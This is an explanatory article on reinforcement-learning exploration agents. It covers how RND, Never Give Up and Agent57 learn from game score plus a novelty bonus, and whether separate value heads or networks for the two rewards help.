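# Separate value heads for novelty and task reward in exploration agents

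## Rewards, critics and novelty bonuses

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. In the simplest case there is one reward, such as the score of a video game. Some agents learn from both an *extrinsic reward*, which comes from the task, and an *intrinsic reward*, or novelty bonus, which the agent computes for itself when it reaches unfamiliar situations. Researchers add the novelty bonus because in some tasks the score hardly ever changes, so an agent trained on the score alone has almost nothing to learn from.

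Three agents built for Atari games matter most here. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) introduced RND. *Never Give Up* (Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues, 2020) introduced an agent of the same name, which *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) developed into the first deep-learning agent to beat the standard human benchmark on all 57 games of the usual Atari suite. All three agents learn to estimate how much reward lies ahead. Whether those estimates show what an agent is pursuing depends on how some terms are defined.

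### Returns and value functions

At each time step the agent is in a *state* s, which in an Atari game is roughly what the screen shows. It takes an *action* a, such as a joystick movement, and the environment returns a reward r and a next state s′. A *policy* π is the rule for acting, where π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s. An *episode* is one run of the task, such as one game from start to "game over".

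What the agent tries to make large is the *return*, a sum of all future rewards in which later ones count for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1. A reward 100 steps away keeps about 37% of its weight with γ = 0.99 and about 90% with γ = 0.999. *Horde* (Sutton, Modayil and colleagues, 2011), a paper on a robot that learns many predictions at once, treats discounting by γ as equivalent to assuming a constant probability of 1 − γ that everything stops at the next step. An agent with γ = 0.99 therefore plans as if the game had a 1% chance of ending at each step.

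The *value function* is the expected return from a given state. In the notation of the textbook by Murphy (2024), *Reinforcement Learning*, it is

V_π(s) = E_π[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | s₀ = s ],

where the subscript π means that the policy π picks every action. Sutton and colleagues treat a value function as the exact answer to a question about the future, and a learned estimate as an approximate answer, good to the extent that it matches. The question has three parts: which reward, which policy, which discount. *Towards model-free RL algorithms that scale well with unstructured data* (2023) defines a general value function by exactly this triple. (The Horde paper has a fourth part, a special reward on termination, which is zero under ordinary discounting.)

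A state's value depends on the policy, the discount factor γ and the reward. For example, an agent stands at a junction in a maze. The left passage leads to a coin worth one point, which the agent picks up on its third action, and the episode then ends. The right passage leads to empty rooms that the agent has never seen. With γ = 0.9, a policy that always goes left has a value of 0.9² = 0.81 at the junction, while a policy that goes left half the time has a value of 0.405. With γ = 0.99, the first policy's value is 0.98. If the agent is rewarded for novelty instead of coins, the right passage may well have the higher value.

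The reward in the question also need not be one the agent seeks. Sutton and colleagues imagine a game that gives a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, then define a second value function that counts 1 for every remaining move. This second function predicts how long the game will last, and a player could estimate it very accurately without wanting a long game.

### How an actor learns from a critic

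A *critic* is a learned estimate of a value function, which the agent uses to learn or choose its actions. In the agents discussed here, a neural network produces this estimate, and a *value head* is an output of the network that estimates one value function. An *actor* is the part of the agent that outputs the policy, which is the set of action probabilities.

The critic could wait until the end of an episode and compare its estimate with the return that actually came in. *Temporal-difference learning* does not wait. After a single step it forms a target from the reward it has just seen plus its own discounted estimate for the next state, and moves the old estimate a little way towards that target:

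V(s) ← V(s) + η[ r + γV(s′) − V(s) ]

Here η is the learning rate and the bracket is the temporal-difference error. Suppose the critic's estimate at the junction is 0.5, the first step to the left gives no reward, and the estimate for the next state is 0.9. The target is 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so the old estimate was 0.31 below the target, and with η = 0.1 it rises to 0.531. Since r and s′ result from the current policy's actions, the critic estimates the value of *that* policy rather than the best one available.

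The actor needs to know which actions did better than usual. Write Q_π(s, a) for the expected return from taking action a in state s and following π afterwards. The *advantage* is the difference

A(s, a) = Q_π(s, a) − V_π(s).

For the policy that goes left half the time, going left has an advantage of 0.81 − 0.405 = +0.405, and going right has an advantage of −0.405. In practice, the agent has to estimate these advantages from the rewards it received and from the critic. The simplest estimate is the one-step temporal-difference error.

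A *policy-gradient* method then adjusts the actor's parameters θ in the direction

A(s, a) · ∇ log π_θ(a|s).

The gradient term points towards parameters that make action a more likely in state s, and the advantage sets the sign and size of the step. Actions with positive advantage become more likely, and those with negative advantage become less likely. Murphy notes that raw policy-gradient estimates can have very high variance. Subtracting a learned value function, V(s), as a baseline reduces this variance.

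In an actor-critic method, the actor chooses actions and the critic only helps train it, so removing the critic after training would not change the agent's behavior. RND is an actor-critic method built on Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient algorithm that limits how far each update can shift the policy.

### Q-learning has no separate actor

A state value alone does not determine what to do, because it does not compare actions. *Q-learning* gets round this by estimating Q(s, a) for every action and letting the policy be whichever action has the highest estimate, argmax_a Q(s, a). Its temporal-difference target is

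r + γ max_a′ Q(s′, a′).

The max means that the update treats the agent as taking the action with the highest estimated value from the next state on, whatever it actually did there. The method can therefore learn from experience collected by another policy, even a poor or partly random one. There is also no actor to train, because the agent's behaviour follows directly from the value estimates. Never Give Up and Agent57 both descend from Q-learning, which is one reason conclusions about RND's critics do not automatically apply to them.

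Some of Horde's learners predict the return of a given policy, and others predict the return of the policy that is greedy with respect to their own estimates. Two networks with the same reward and discount can therefore estimate different quantities if they evaluate different policies.

### Why sparse reward calls for a bonus

Murphy describes a reward as *sparse* when it is zero for almost all states and actions. If every reward so far has been zero and the critic has learned to predict zero, the temporal-difference errors are also zero and provide no basis for favoring one action over another when updating the actor.

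Montezuma's Revenge is the usual example of a game with sparse rewards. The player steers an explorer through 24 rooms on the first level, past skulls, laser gates and disappearing bridges, collecting keys to open doors. Burda and colleagues point out that rewards are hundreds of steps apart even under optimal play. An agent that acts at random needs a few hundred thousand steps, on average, to reach the first room's key, and a few million to get out of that room. The simplest remedy is to mix random actions into an otherwise greedy policy. According to Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, this works remarkably well when rewards are dense, but the number of steps it needs grows exponentially with the size of the state space.

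A novelty bonus fills the gap by rewarding progress that does not yet change the score. In Burda and colleagues' comparison on Montezuma's Revenge, PPO with the game score alone averaged 2,497 points and RND averaged 8,152, against a cited human average of 4,753. The gain depends heavily on the game. On Gravitar, RND did not consistently beat PPO, and on Pitfall! neither agent found any positive reward.

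Burda and colleagues trained an agent on the novelty bonus alone, and it still found more than half of the rooms. Its score also rose, because reaching new rooms requires keys, and collecting them earns points. So a rising score does not by itself show that an agent is pursuing the score.

### Two ways to compute novelty

If an environment has few enough states, the agent can count its visits to each one. A bonus of 1/n(s) or 1/√n(s), where n(s) is the number of visits to state s, is large for new states and shrinks as visits accumulate. Counting fails on Atari screens because the agent rarely sees exactly the same image twice, so the count needs to generalise to similar images.

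RND gets one from prediction error. It uses two neural networks. The *target network* f has random weights that never change, and it turns each observation into a list of numbers with no particular meaning. The *predictor network* f̂ trains on the observations the agent collects and learns to reproduce those numbers. The bonus for reaching state s′ is the squared error

i = ‖f̂(s′) − f(s′)‖².

Neural networks tend to make smaller errors on inputs similar to their training data, so the predictor's error is small in familiar rooms and large in unfamiliar ones. Burda and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits. They trained the predictor on a mixture of zeros and one other digit, and its error on unseen images of the other digit fell as the number of training examples of that digit increased. The test also partly addresses the concern that the predictor might learn to copy the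 target network everywhere, which would remove the bonus in places the agent has never visited, because ordinary gradient descent did not overgeneralise in this way on the digits.

The agent divides the bonus by a running estimate of the standard deviation of the intrinsic returns, because the size of the raw error varies between games and over training. The scaled bonus for a given state still fades as the predictor learns. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues regard this as a basic limitation because the agent has no incentive to return to a state that has lost its novelty, even if unexplored territory lies just beyond it.

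Their own bonus has two factors. The first measures novelty within the current episode. An *embedding network* turns each observation into a short vector, and the agent stores these vectors in a memory that it empties at the start of every episode. The embedding network learns by guessing, from two consecutive observations, which action the agent took between them. Details that the agent's actions do not affect are no help in that guess, so the vectors tend to leave them out. To score a new observation x, the agent finds its k nearest neighbours in the memory and computes

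r_episodic = 1 / ( √(Σ K) + c ),

where each K is a similarity, equal to 1 for an identical vector and close to 0 for a distant one, and c = 0.001 stops the fraction from blowing up. The sum plays the part of a visit count. With ten neighbours, all identical to x, the bonus is about 0.32. With all ten at a typical distance it is about 9.9, since the paper's formula then makes each K roughly 0.001. (The full algorithm adds a cut-off that sets the bonus to zero when the similarity is very high.)

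The second factor, α, measures novelty over the agent's whole lifetime and comes from an RND error. It equals 1 when the error is average and goes up by 1 for each standard deviation above that. The agent clips it between 1 and 5 and multiplies:

r_intrinsic = r_episodic × min{ max{α, 1}, 5 }.

The lifelong factor's floor of 1 matters more than its ceiling, because it means the factor can only increase the within-episode bonus. A room that the agent has visited in thousands of earlier games still earns the full within-episode bonus the first time the agent enters it in a new game, so this bonus doesn't fade over training as RND's does. Removing the lifelong factor from the full agent lowered its score on Montezuma's Revenge from about 10,400 to 3,000, but on Pitfall! the change was small compared with the variation between runs.

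### The noisy-TV problem

An agent rewarded for its prediction errors can keep earning reward from anything random, because it cannot learn to predict noise. If its maze contains a television showing static, the agent may stay in front of the screen and stop exploring.

A novelty bonus based on prediction error can trap an agent where outcomes are random. Burda and colleagues observed this in a variant of RND whose predictor had to forecast features of the *next* observation from the current one and the action. Their version of the games sometimes repeats the previous action at random, so near a doorway the predictor cannot reliably predict whether one more step will cross it. The variant ended up oscillating between two rooms of Montezuma's Revenge and averaged 400 points. Standard RND avoids this trap because its target is a fixed, deterministic function of the current observation.

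RND does not avoid every version of the problem. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues built a maze whose walls change colour at random on every step, so that almost every image is new. An RND agent learned to stay alive there but did not explore, whereas their own agent, which used a learned embedding, searched the maze branch by branch. Better training would not necessarily help. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) analyse a machine that makes the agent choose permanently between learning whether an alarm will ever ring and keeping a random display switched on. Under the prediction-error rewards they study, and under a count-based bonus over a long enough run, every *optimal* policy picks the display. They do not analyse RND or Never Give Up, but their result shows that a novelty bonus can be an imperfect stand-in for learning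 about the world even when the agent maximises it perfectly.

### One policy, two rewards

The bonus, then, is a second reward with its own quirks, and the usual practice is to add it to the first:

r = r_extrinsic + β · r_intrinsic.

This weighted sum is the *mixture*, and β is the *mixture weight*. The policy trains on the mixture, although researchers normally judge the agent by the extrinsic reward alone. A critic can estimate only the future game score, or only the future novelty, while the policy optimizes the mixture. This raises the question of what an observer can learn about the policy's goal from such a critic. RND fits one value head to each reward and trains a single policy on their weighted sum. Never Give Up uses one value network that receives the weighting as an input, and Agent57 splits that network in two.

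## How RND trains two value heads and one actor

An RND agent plays for a short stretch with its current policy, scores each step for novelty, updates its networks on the data it has just collected, and then discards the data. Burda and colleagues ran this loop 30,000 times in a standard training run. The agent keeps game score and novelty separate through most of the loop and merges them only when it updates the actor, because that update requires a single number per action.

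### One network with three outputs

The actor and the two value heads are outputs of one network. Its input is the last four screens, shrunk to 84 × 84 grey pixels. In the code OpenAI released with the paper, the standard version passes these screens through three convolutional layers, which pick out visual patterns, and then two fully connected layers. The actor and both heads share these five layers. The actor then has one more layer of its own, and the two heads share another. Each head is a final linear unit that outputs one number, V_E for extrinsic reward or V_I for intrinsic reward. A second version adds a recurrent memory, because the screen shows how many keys the explorer is carrying but not which doors it has opened.

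The value heads supply estimates for the actor's update, and they also affect the actor through the five layers they share with it. Correcting an error in V_I changes those layers, and so changes the features the actor uses to pick its actions.

The target and predictor networks that produce the novelty bonus are separate from this network and have no layers in common with it.

### Collecting a rollout and computing the bonus

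In each iteration, the agent plays 128 copies of the game in parallel for 128 steps each, which yields 128 × 128 = 16,384 transitions. A step lasts four frames, so each 128-step *rollout* covers about eight and a half seconds of play, and 30,000 iterations total 1.97 billion frames.

For each transition, the agent stores the state, the action, the next state and two rewards. It clips the extrinsic reward to between −1 and 1, so rewards of 100 and 1,000 points both count as 1. V_E therefore predicts the discounted sum of clipped rewards, not points. In a game where every reward is worth at least one point, this sum is a discounted count of scoring events.

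The bonus is RND's prediction error on the next state, computed from only the latest screen. The agent subtracts a running mean from each pixel, divides by a running standard deviation and clips the result to between −5 and 5. A random agent plays briefly before training to initialize the mean and standard deviation. Burda and colleagues call this normalization crucial because the fixed target network cannot adapt to the scale of the input. Without it, the target's outputs may hardly differ between screens, so the prediction error would carry little information about novelty. Yuan, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024) found the same sensitivity in *RLeXplore*, a library and comparison of eight kinds of intrinsic reward. When they only rescaled pixels to between 0 and 1, RND earned no reward on Super Mario Bros.

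Once the rollout is complete, the agent normalises the bonuses but not the extrinsic rewards.

### Two returns and two advantages

The agent now has two streams of reward, and it computes a separate return and a separate advantage for each. Both calculations use *generalised advantage estimation*, which adds up temporal-difference errors over the rest of the rollout:

A_t = δ_t + (γλ)δ_{t+1} + (γλ)²δ_{t+2} + …

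Here δ_t is the one-step temporal-difference error at time t, and λ controls how much later errors count in the sum. With λ = 0, only the first error counts, so the estimate depends heavily on the critic. With λ = 1, the estimate uses all the rewards left in the rollout, which makes it noisier. RND sets λ to 0.95 for both rewards. The discount factor is 0.999 for the score and 0.99 for novelty. The intrinsic return continues past "game over", while the extrinsic return stops there.

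With these settings, an error 50 steps ahead keeps about 7% of its weight in A_E and 5% in A_I. Rewards in Montezuma's Revenge are so far apart that most rollouts contain no extrinsic reward. The actor has to learn about a distant key through V_E, which has gradually come to give higher estimates for states on the way to the key.

Take some invented numbers. The explorer leaves a familiar route to a key and steps into a corridor it has rarely seen. The step earns no score, and V_E is 0.9 before it and 0.6 after it. The extrinsic error is

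0 + 0.999 × 0.6 − 0.9 ≈ −0.3.

The same step earns a normalised bonus of 0.5, and V_I is 0.69 before it and 1.0 after it. The intrinsic error is

0.5 + 0.99 × 1.0 − 0.69 = +0.8.

If all later errors in the rollout are zero, the advantages equal these errors, so A_E = −0.3 and A_I = +0.8. Going into the corridor was worse than usual for the score and better than usual for novelty.

### Where the weights enter

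The paper is ambiguous about the next step. Its pseudocode adds the advantages as A = A_I + A_E, with equal weight, but its list of hyperparameters gives a coefficient of 2 for extrinsic reward and 1 for intrinsic reward. The released code settles the matter by multiplying the advantages by the coefficients:

A = 2A_E + A_I.

For the step into the corridor, this gives 2(−0.3) + 0.8 = +0.2. The result is positive, so the update makes the action more likely, even though the agent estimates that it was bad for the score.

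The plain sum would have been +0.5, which has the same sign as the weighted sum, but the signs can differ. If A_E were −0.5, the plain sum would be +0.3 and the weighted sum −0.2, so an agent built from the pseudocode alone would reinforce an action that the released agent discourages.

The hyperparameter list describes the numbers as reward coefficients, but the code applies them to the advantages. In principle this makes no difference to the actor, because returns are sums of rewards, so doubling every extrinsic reward would also double the extrinsic return, V_E and A_E. Weighting the advantages keeps each value head in its own units, so V_E estimates the clipped score rather than twice that score.

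### Updating the actor, the heads and the predictor

PPO then updates the actor with the combined advantage. Let ρ be the probability of the action under the policy being trained, divided by its probability under the policy that collected the data. For each transition PPO maximises

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 0.9, 1.1) · A ).

Suppose the actor gave entering the corridor a probability of 20%. Since A = +0.2, the objective grows as the probability rises, but only up to 22%, where ρ reaches 1.1. Above that, this transition no longer raises the probability. If A were negative, the transition would lower the probability instead, but only to 18%. The objective also includes a small term, with a weight of 0.001, that rewards the actor for keeping its action probabilities spread out.

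Each head is trained by regression to reduce the squared difference between its estimate and the return for its own reward. In the example, the extrinsic return is about 0.6, so V_E, the estimate of future score in this state, moves down from 0.9 towards 0.6. The intrinsic return is 1.49, so V_I moves up from 0.69 towards 1.49. The same update raises the probability of the action taken, even though its extrinsic return was lower than V_E.

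The agent splits the 16,384 transitions into four batches and goes through all of them four times, which makes 16 gradient steps per iteration. The novelty predictor trains during the same phase, but on only a quarter of the data. Burda and colleagues used this fraction when they moved from 32 parallel games to 128, so that the predictor would not learn four times as fast and make the bonus fade before the policy could exploit it. The exact fraction may not matter much, since Yuan and colleagues varied the share of data used to train such auxiliary networks from 1% to 100% and found no setting that was generally best across their bonuses and environments.

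The next rollout uses the new policy and a predictor with slightly lower error on the rooms the agent has just visited, so the agent now earns a slightly smaller bonus for returning to them.

### The Atari results

Burda and colleagues tested RND in 2018 on six Atari games with sparse rewards. They compared it with PPO trained on the game score alone and with the variant that uses a *forward-dynamics* bonus, which is based on forecasting the next screen. The final mean scores, with three training runs per game for RND, were as follows.

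| Game | RND | PPO, no bonus | Forward-dynamics bonus | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 8,152 | 2,497 | 400 | 4,753 |
| Venture | 1,859 | 0 | 1,712 | 1,188 |
| Private Eye | 8,666 | 105 | 33 | 69,571 |
| Gravitar | 3,906 | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,351 |
| Solaris | 3,282 | 3,387 | 3,246 | 12,327 |
| Pitfall! | −3 | 0 | 0 | 6,464 |

The paper became known for its result on Montezuma's Revenge. The best earlier score in the comparison was 3,700, and to the authors' knowledge no method had beaten the average human there without demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. With 1,024 parallel games the mean score rose to 10,070, and one long run with 32 games visited all 24 rooms of the first level, completed the level once and reached a best score of 17,500. These figures are now of historical interest, since Agent57 passed the human benchmark on all six of these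 games two years later.

The agent seldom finished the level, which has four keys and six doors. Any key opens any door and disappears in the process, and the last room lies behind two doors. To get there, the agent has to leave two easier doors shut, although opening them would earn points at once. Saving a key therefore has a negative A_E, and because the actor is trained on the weighted sum, it learns to save keys only if A_I is positive and more than twice as large as A_E in magnitude. According to Burda and colleagues, the novelty bonus was not a large enough incentive, and the agent found the strategy by chance only rarely.

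None of the scores in the table isolates the effect of the second value head. The forward-dynamics agent also had two heads, so the gap between its score of 400 and RND's 8,152 is due to the kind of bonus. PPO without a bonus scored 2,497, but it had no intrinsic reward to estimate, so its gap with RND reflects the combined effect of the bonus and everything added with it, including the second head.

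### Do two heads help in themselves?

Burda and colleagues used two value heads because a single head cannot combine a return that stops at "game over" with one that continues past it, or returns with different discount factors. They also expected two heads to help where neither difference applies, since each part of the return then supplies its own training signal. They thought this might be especially useful for exploration because the bonus for a given state shrinks over training, while the game's scoring rules stay the same.

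Burda and colleagues expected two value heads to do better than one, and they tested this on Montezuma's Revenge. One agent had a single head for the summed reward, and another had a separate head for each reward. Both rewards were episodic, meaning that their returns stopped at "game over", and both discount factors were 0.99. The comparison used five seeds (independent runs with different random starting points) and was made with and without recurrent memory. The single head did slightly better, but Burda and colleagues kept two heads for the remaining experiments because they wanted to combine different kinds of return.

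A "slightly better" result on five seeds is weak evidence in favour of one head. Elsewhere in the paper, the authors repeated one of their best settings with ten seeds instead of five and got a markedly different average. They attributed the difference mostly to the game itself, where a choice such as leaving the first room to the left or right can decide how a whole run turns out, though an older version of the code may also have contributed. The safer conclusion is that two heads brought no visible benefit.

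Yuan and colleagues reached the opposite result on Procgen-Maze, a game in which the agent must find a goal in a maze. Two heads whose advantages the agent adds together did better than a single head trained on the sum of the two rewards, both on one fixed maze and on a set of 200. The team ran five seeds of 25 million steps each, and their settings list a single discount factor, 0.999.

The benefit of two value heads is clearest on the single maze, where the agent without a bonus never found the goal, one-head agents earned only an occasional reward, and two-head agents did significantly better. On 200 mazes, the agent without a bonus already reached the goal about half the time, because the goal is near the start in some mazes. Yuan and colleagues say in one place that all their methods beat this agent, but in another that the bonuses did not beat it significantly on the 200 mazes. They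 report the comparison as learning curves without a table of final scores, so the size of the gain is hard to estimate.

### What the explanations predict

Some algebra narrows down where a difference could come from. If both rewards have the same discount factor and the same episode boundaries, the weighted sum of the two temporal-difference errors is

2δ_E + δ_I = (2r_E + r_I) + γ[2V_E(s′) + V_I(s′)] − [2V_E(s) + V_I(s)].

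This is the same error that a single critic would have if it were trained on the mixture 2r_E + r_I and estimated 2V_E + V_I. If all the heads were perfectly accurate, the actor would receive the same advantages under either design, so a second head does not change what the policy is trained to maximise. Any benefit has to come from how well, or how quickly, the network learns its estimates.

One way two value heads might help the actor is by providing extra supervision. Suppose that in some state V_E is 0.2 too high and V_I is 0.4 too low. The total gives V_E a weight of 2 and V_I a weight of 1, so the errors cancel (2 × 0.2 − 0.4 = 0). A single head that predicted this total would receive no correction, but two heads would each receive one. Because the actor learns from the total, which was already right, these corrections can help it only indirectly, by improving the shared layers or the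 estimates for other states.

The argument from the shrinking bonus has a similar problem. Suppose the expected future score in a room stays at 1 while the expected future novelty falls from 3 to 1 over training. A single head has to track the weighted total as it falls from 5 to 3. With two heads, only V_I has to change, which helps anyone who wants a steady estimate of the score. But if V_I lags 0.5 behind the fading bonus, the total the actor uses is off by 0.5, just as it would be if a single head lagged by the same amount.

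Both explanations show why a second value head could help, but not that it must. They apply to both experiments, including the test on Montezuma's Revenge, where the bonus was shrinking and the extrinsic reward was sparse but two heads showed no benefit. Whether the second head helps must therefore depend on something else.

One possible explanation is the length of training. A standard RND run has about 20 times as many agent steps as the Procgen-Maze runs, and a design that only speeds up the critic's early learning would look much better in the shorter runs. The tasks also differ. In Montezuma's Revenge, rewards are scattered through the level and collecting them also opens new rooms, so the task and novelty rewards often favour the same actions. In a maze with a single goal, the agent may collect novelty rewards for a long time before the score changes. Yuan and colleagues also do not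 specify whether the intrinsic return of their two-head agent stopped at the end of an episode in this comparison. If it continued, as in RND, they changed two things at once.

Neither paper measured the critics' accuracy, which would be the most direct check. Another check would be to freeze the novelty predictor partway through training, so that the bonus stops shrinking, and see whether the advantage of two heads disappears. On the existing evidence, two heads are necessary when the returns differ in kind, and may help on some tasks when they don't.

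### Use since 2018

Researchers were still using the design in 2025. *Adventurer* (Liu and Liu, 2025) trains an agent with PPO, fits a separate advantage function to each reward and combines them as A = A_E + 0.3A_I. Liu and Liu also tried weights of 0.2 and 0.5, and report that performance was not very sensitive to the choice.

Adventurer's contribution is a new measure of novelty. An encoder network compresses each state into a short code, and a generator network is trained to rebuild the state from that code. Both learn only from visited states, in competition with a third network, the discriminator, which is trained to distinguish real pairs of state and code from generated ones. The generator rebuilds familiar states well and unfamiliar ones badly. The novelty score gives 90% weight to the error in the rebuilt state and 10% to the difference between the discriminator's internal features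 for the real and rebuilt states.

Before using this score as a reward, the agent subtracts the score's running average, adds the average extrinsic reward and divides by the score's standard deviation. When extrinsic reward is rare, a state of average novelty gets a bonus of about zero and a very familiar one gets a negative bonus, whereas RND's bonus is never negative. Both agents combine their advantages in the same way, but their intrinsic critics estimate different quantities, so the weight of 0.3 is not directly comparable with RND's ratio of 1 to 2.

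Over six seeds, Adventurer beat RND by more than 20% on Montezuma's Revenge and Gravitar and did about equally well on Solaris. When controlling a simulated robot arm that picks up and places an object, both agents reached a success rate of about 40% after roughly 100,000 samples, while PPO without a bonus needed 400,000.

Those comparisons test the novelty measure. Liu and Liu did not run a version with a single critic, so their results do not show whether separate critics help. They repeat the argument that the bonus changes over training and the extrinsic reward does not. They also conjecture that a mixture of the two rewards is hard to learn because the bonus arrives at every step while the score rarely changes. This conjecture would fit the result on the single Procgen maze. It fits less well with Montezuma's Revenge, where the bonus is also dense and the extrinsic reward sparse.

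Software libraries also implement this design. CleanRL's *Random Network Distillation (RND)* documents a compact reimplementation that scored 7,100 on Montezuma's Revenge in a single run, not far below the original 8,152. Yuan and colleagues cite CleanRL for their two-head design. ML-Agents, a toolkit from the game engine maker Unity, has a more general module that creates one value output for each named reward signal, and one of its automated tests builds five outputs at once.

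## From one value network in Never Give Up to two in Agent57

Never Give Up learns from a mixture of score and novelty, as RND does, but it has a single value network rather than RND's two value heads. That network estimates only the return on the whole mixture.

### One network for 32 mixtures

Never Give Up learns a family of policies, each of which maximises a different mixture:

r_i = r_E + β_i r_I.

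The standard agent has 32 policies. The first has β = 0 and ignores novelty, the last has β = 0.3, and most of the others have values close to 0 or 0.3.

The agent trains one network instead of 32. The network is written Q(x, a, β_i), where x is the current observation. It is a *universal value function approximator*, which takes a description of the goal as an extra input so that a single set of weights can represent many value functions. Here the description is a list of 32 numbers, with a 1 in the position of the chosen policy and zeros everywhere else.

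Convolutional layers process the screen, and a recurrent memory combines the result with this list, the previous action, and the previous task reward and novelty bonus. The novelty bonus is an input because it depends on everything the agent has seen in the episode, which a single screen does not show. The network outputs one number per action, which for β = 0.3 estimates task reward and novelty bonus together.

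Subtracting Q(x, a, 0) from Q(x, a, 0.3) does not recover the novelty part, because Q(x, a, 0) is based on the agent going on to maximise the score, while Q(x, a, 0.3) is based on it going on to maximise the mixture. The discount factors also differ, at 0.997 for Q(x, a, 0) and 0.99 for Q(x, a, 0.3).

Never Give Up is a Q-learning agent, so it has no actor network. Its policy for β_i takes the action with the highest Q(x, a, β_i). In both papers, "actors" are the 256 programs that play copies of the game in parallel and collect data. Each actor mostly follows the greedy policy for one β, with some random actions, and stores its recordings in a shared *replay buffer*. A separate program, the *learner*, samples sequences from the buffer and updates the network.

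The learner normally trains each policy only on sequences generated with that policy's own β, so training one policy helps the others through shared weights rather than shared data. When Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues mixed in an equal amount of data from the other policies, average performance on hard exploration games fell slightly.

### Switching novelty seeking off

Never Give Up's novelty bonus does not fade over training as RND's does, so it continues to influence any policy that trains on it. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues point out that this exploratory behaviour is hard to turn off because the value function itself encodes it. The network is trained on the sum of the task reward and the novelty bonus, so it has no separate estimate of the task reward that the agent could act on instead. Setting β to zero after training would change the agent's future rewards, but not its Q-values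 until it retrained.

The remedy was to include β = 0 in the family from the start, so that the agent can switch off novelty seeking by acting on Q(x, a, 0). The table gives scores for one trained agent with β set to 0 and to 0.3. For comparison, it also gives scores for R2D2, the Q-learning agent that Never Give Up builds on, trained with the same loss but no bonus.

| Game | R2D2, no bonus | Never Give Up, β = 0 | Never Give Up, β = 0.3 |
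|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 20.9 | 19.6 | −9.7 |
| Boxing | 100.0 | 99.7 | 3.8 |
| Q*bert | 398,600 | 451,900 | 449,000 |
| Pitfall! | −5 | 7,800 | 1,300 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,300 | 10,400 | 16,800 |
| Ice Hockey | 85.1 | −4.1 | −0.5 |
| Surround | 9.8 | −9.6 | −7.3 |

On Pong, the full agent plays near-perfectly with β = 0 as input and poorly with β = 0.3, using the same weights. An agent trained only on β = 0.3 scored −9.4, about the same as the full agent at that setting, and had no β = 0 policy to use instead.

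On Pitfall!, the score-only policy (β = 0) benefits from what the other policies learn. R2D2 never achieved a positive score there, because an agent has to cross many rooms before it finds any reward. Never Give Up crossed 14 rooms before its first reward, and its score-only policy could then use skills that the shared network had learned from novelty. The agent did much worse with only two policies, β = 0 and β = 0.3, scoring −1.6 on Pitfall! and 40,600 on Private Eye, compared with 8,400 and 100,000 for the main 32-policy agent. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues suggest that a smooth range of policies makes training more efficient, since the two extremes may behave very differently.

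In Montezuma's Revenge, unusually, the novelty-seeking policy earned the higher score. Reaching the second level requires many actions that look bad for the score in the short term, such as saving keys, and the β = 0 policy did not learn their long-term value.

The β = 0 policy failed badly on Surround and Ice Hockey, which R2D2 had mastered without a bonus. Setting β = 0 means the policy no longer maximises novelty, but it still shares its weights with 31 other mixtures. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues cited these two games as cases where the exploring and scoring policies may be "almost adversarial", too different for one network to represent well.

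### Agent57's two networks and one policy

In the Agent57 paper, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues report that Never Give Up can fail to learn its family of value functions even in simple environments. This happens especially when the two rewards differ in scale and sparsity, or when one is noisier than the other. They conjecture that rewards of such different kinds are hard to learn as a single sum, so Agent57 splits the value in two:

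Q(x, a, j) = Q_E(x, a, j) + β_j Q_I(x, a, j).

Here j is the index of a policy and identifies its mixture weight and discount factor. Q_E and Q_I are separate networks with the same architecture but no shared weights, whereas RND's two heads share most of their layers. Agent57 keeps the conditioning of Never Give Up by giving both networks j as an input. With 32 policies, the two networks together represent 64 value functions.

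Agent57 has no actor network either. Its policy is the greedy action of the weighted sum:

π_j(x) = argmax_a [ Q_E(x, a, j) + β_j Q_I(x, a, j) ].

Each of the 256 data-collecting programs follows this rule but takes a random action on some steps, from 40% of steps in the most random program to about 0.03% in the least.

The learner trains both networks on the same sequences from the replay buffer, but Q_E learns from the extrinsic reward and Q_I from the intrinsic one. Each has its own loss based on *Retrace*, a method for evaluating one policy from data that another policy collected. The policy under evaluation is the *target policy* π, and the policy that collected the data is the *behaviour policy* μ. Retrace adds up discounted temporal-difference errors along a sequence, as generalised advantage estimation does, but it multiplies each later error by a factor for every action in between:

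c = λ min( 1, π(a|x) / μ(a|x) ), with λ = 0.95.

If the behaviour policy took a random action that the target policy would never take, then π(a|x) = 0 and the errors after that action do not affect the estimate of the target policy's value.

Both losses use the same target policy, which is greedy with respect to the weighted sum Q_E + βQ_I. Suppose that in the next state, an action towards a coin has Q_E = 0.9 and Q_I = 1, while an action away from it has Q_E = 0.2 and Q_I = 5. With β = 0.3, the totals are 1.2 and 1.7, so the target policy moves away from the coin. The target for Q_E then uses 0.2, the extrinsic value of moving away, even though moving towards the coin has an extrinsic value of 0.9.

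Under idealised conditions, splitting the value network in two leaves the optimal policy unchanged, so the purpose of the split is to make the values easier to learn. Each network can adapt to the scale and noise of its own reward and has its own optimiser statistics, which set the size of its learning steps.

The agent in the main experiments departs slightly from the weighted sum of returns. Both networks learn compressed values, which for a positive return z are

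h(z) = √(z + 1) − 1 + 0.001z,

and the agent adds these values without undoing the compression. Take β = 0.3 and one action worth 100 in score and 0 in novelty, and another worth 60 in score and 100 in novelty. The first has the higher true total, 100 against 90. After compression the second is ahead, by 9.6 to 9.1. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues conjecture that the resulting policy maximises a non-linear combination of the rewards. A variant that undid the compression before adding performed about as well.

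### The random coin experiment

The clearest test of the split used an empty room of 15 × 15 squares, where an agent and a coin start at random positions. The agent can move up, down, left or right, and an episode lasts at most 200 steps. Stepping on the coin gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode.

The best policy for the score takes the shortest path to the coin and earns an extrinsic return of 1. If the novelty bonus is large enough, the best policy for the combined reward visits as many other squares as it can and avoids the coin, because touching it would end the episode. Its extrinsic return is 0.

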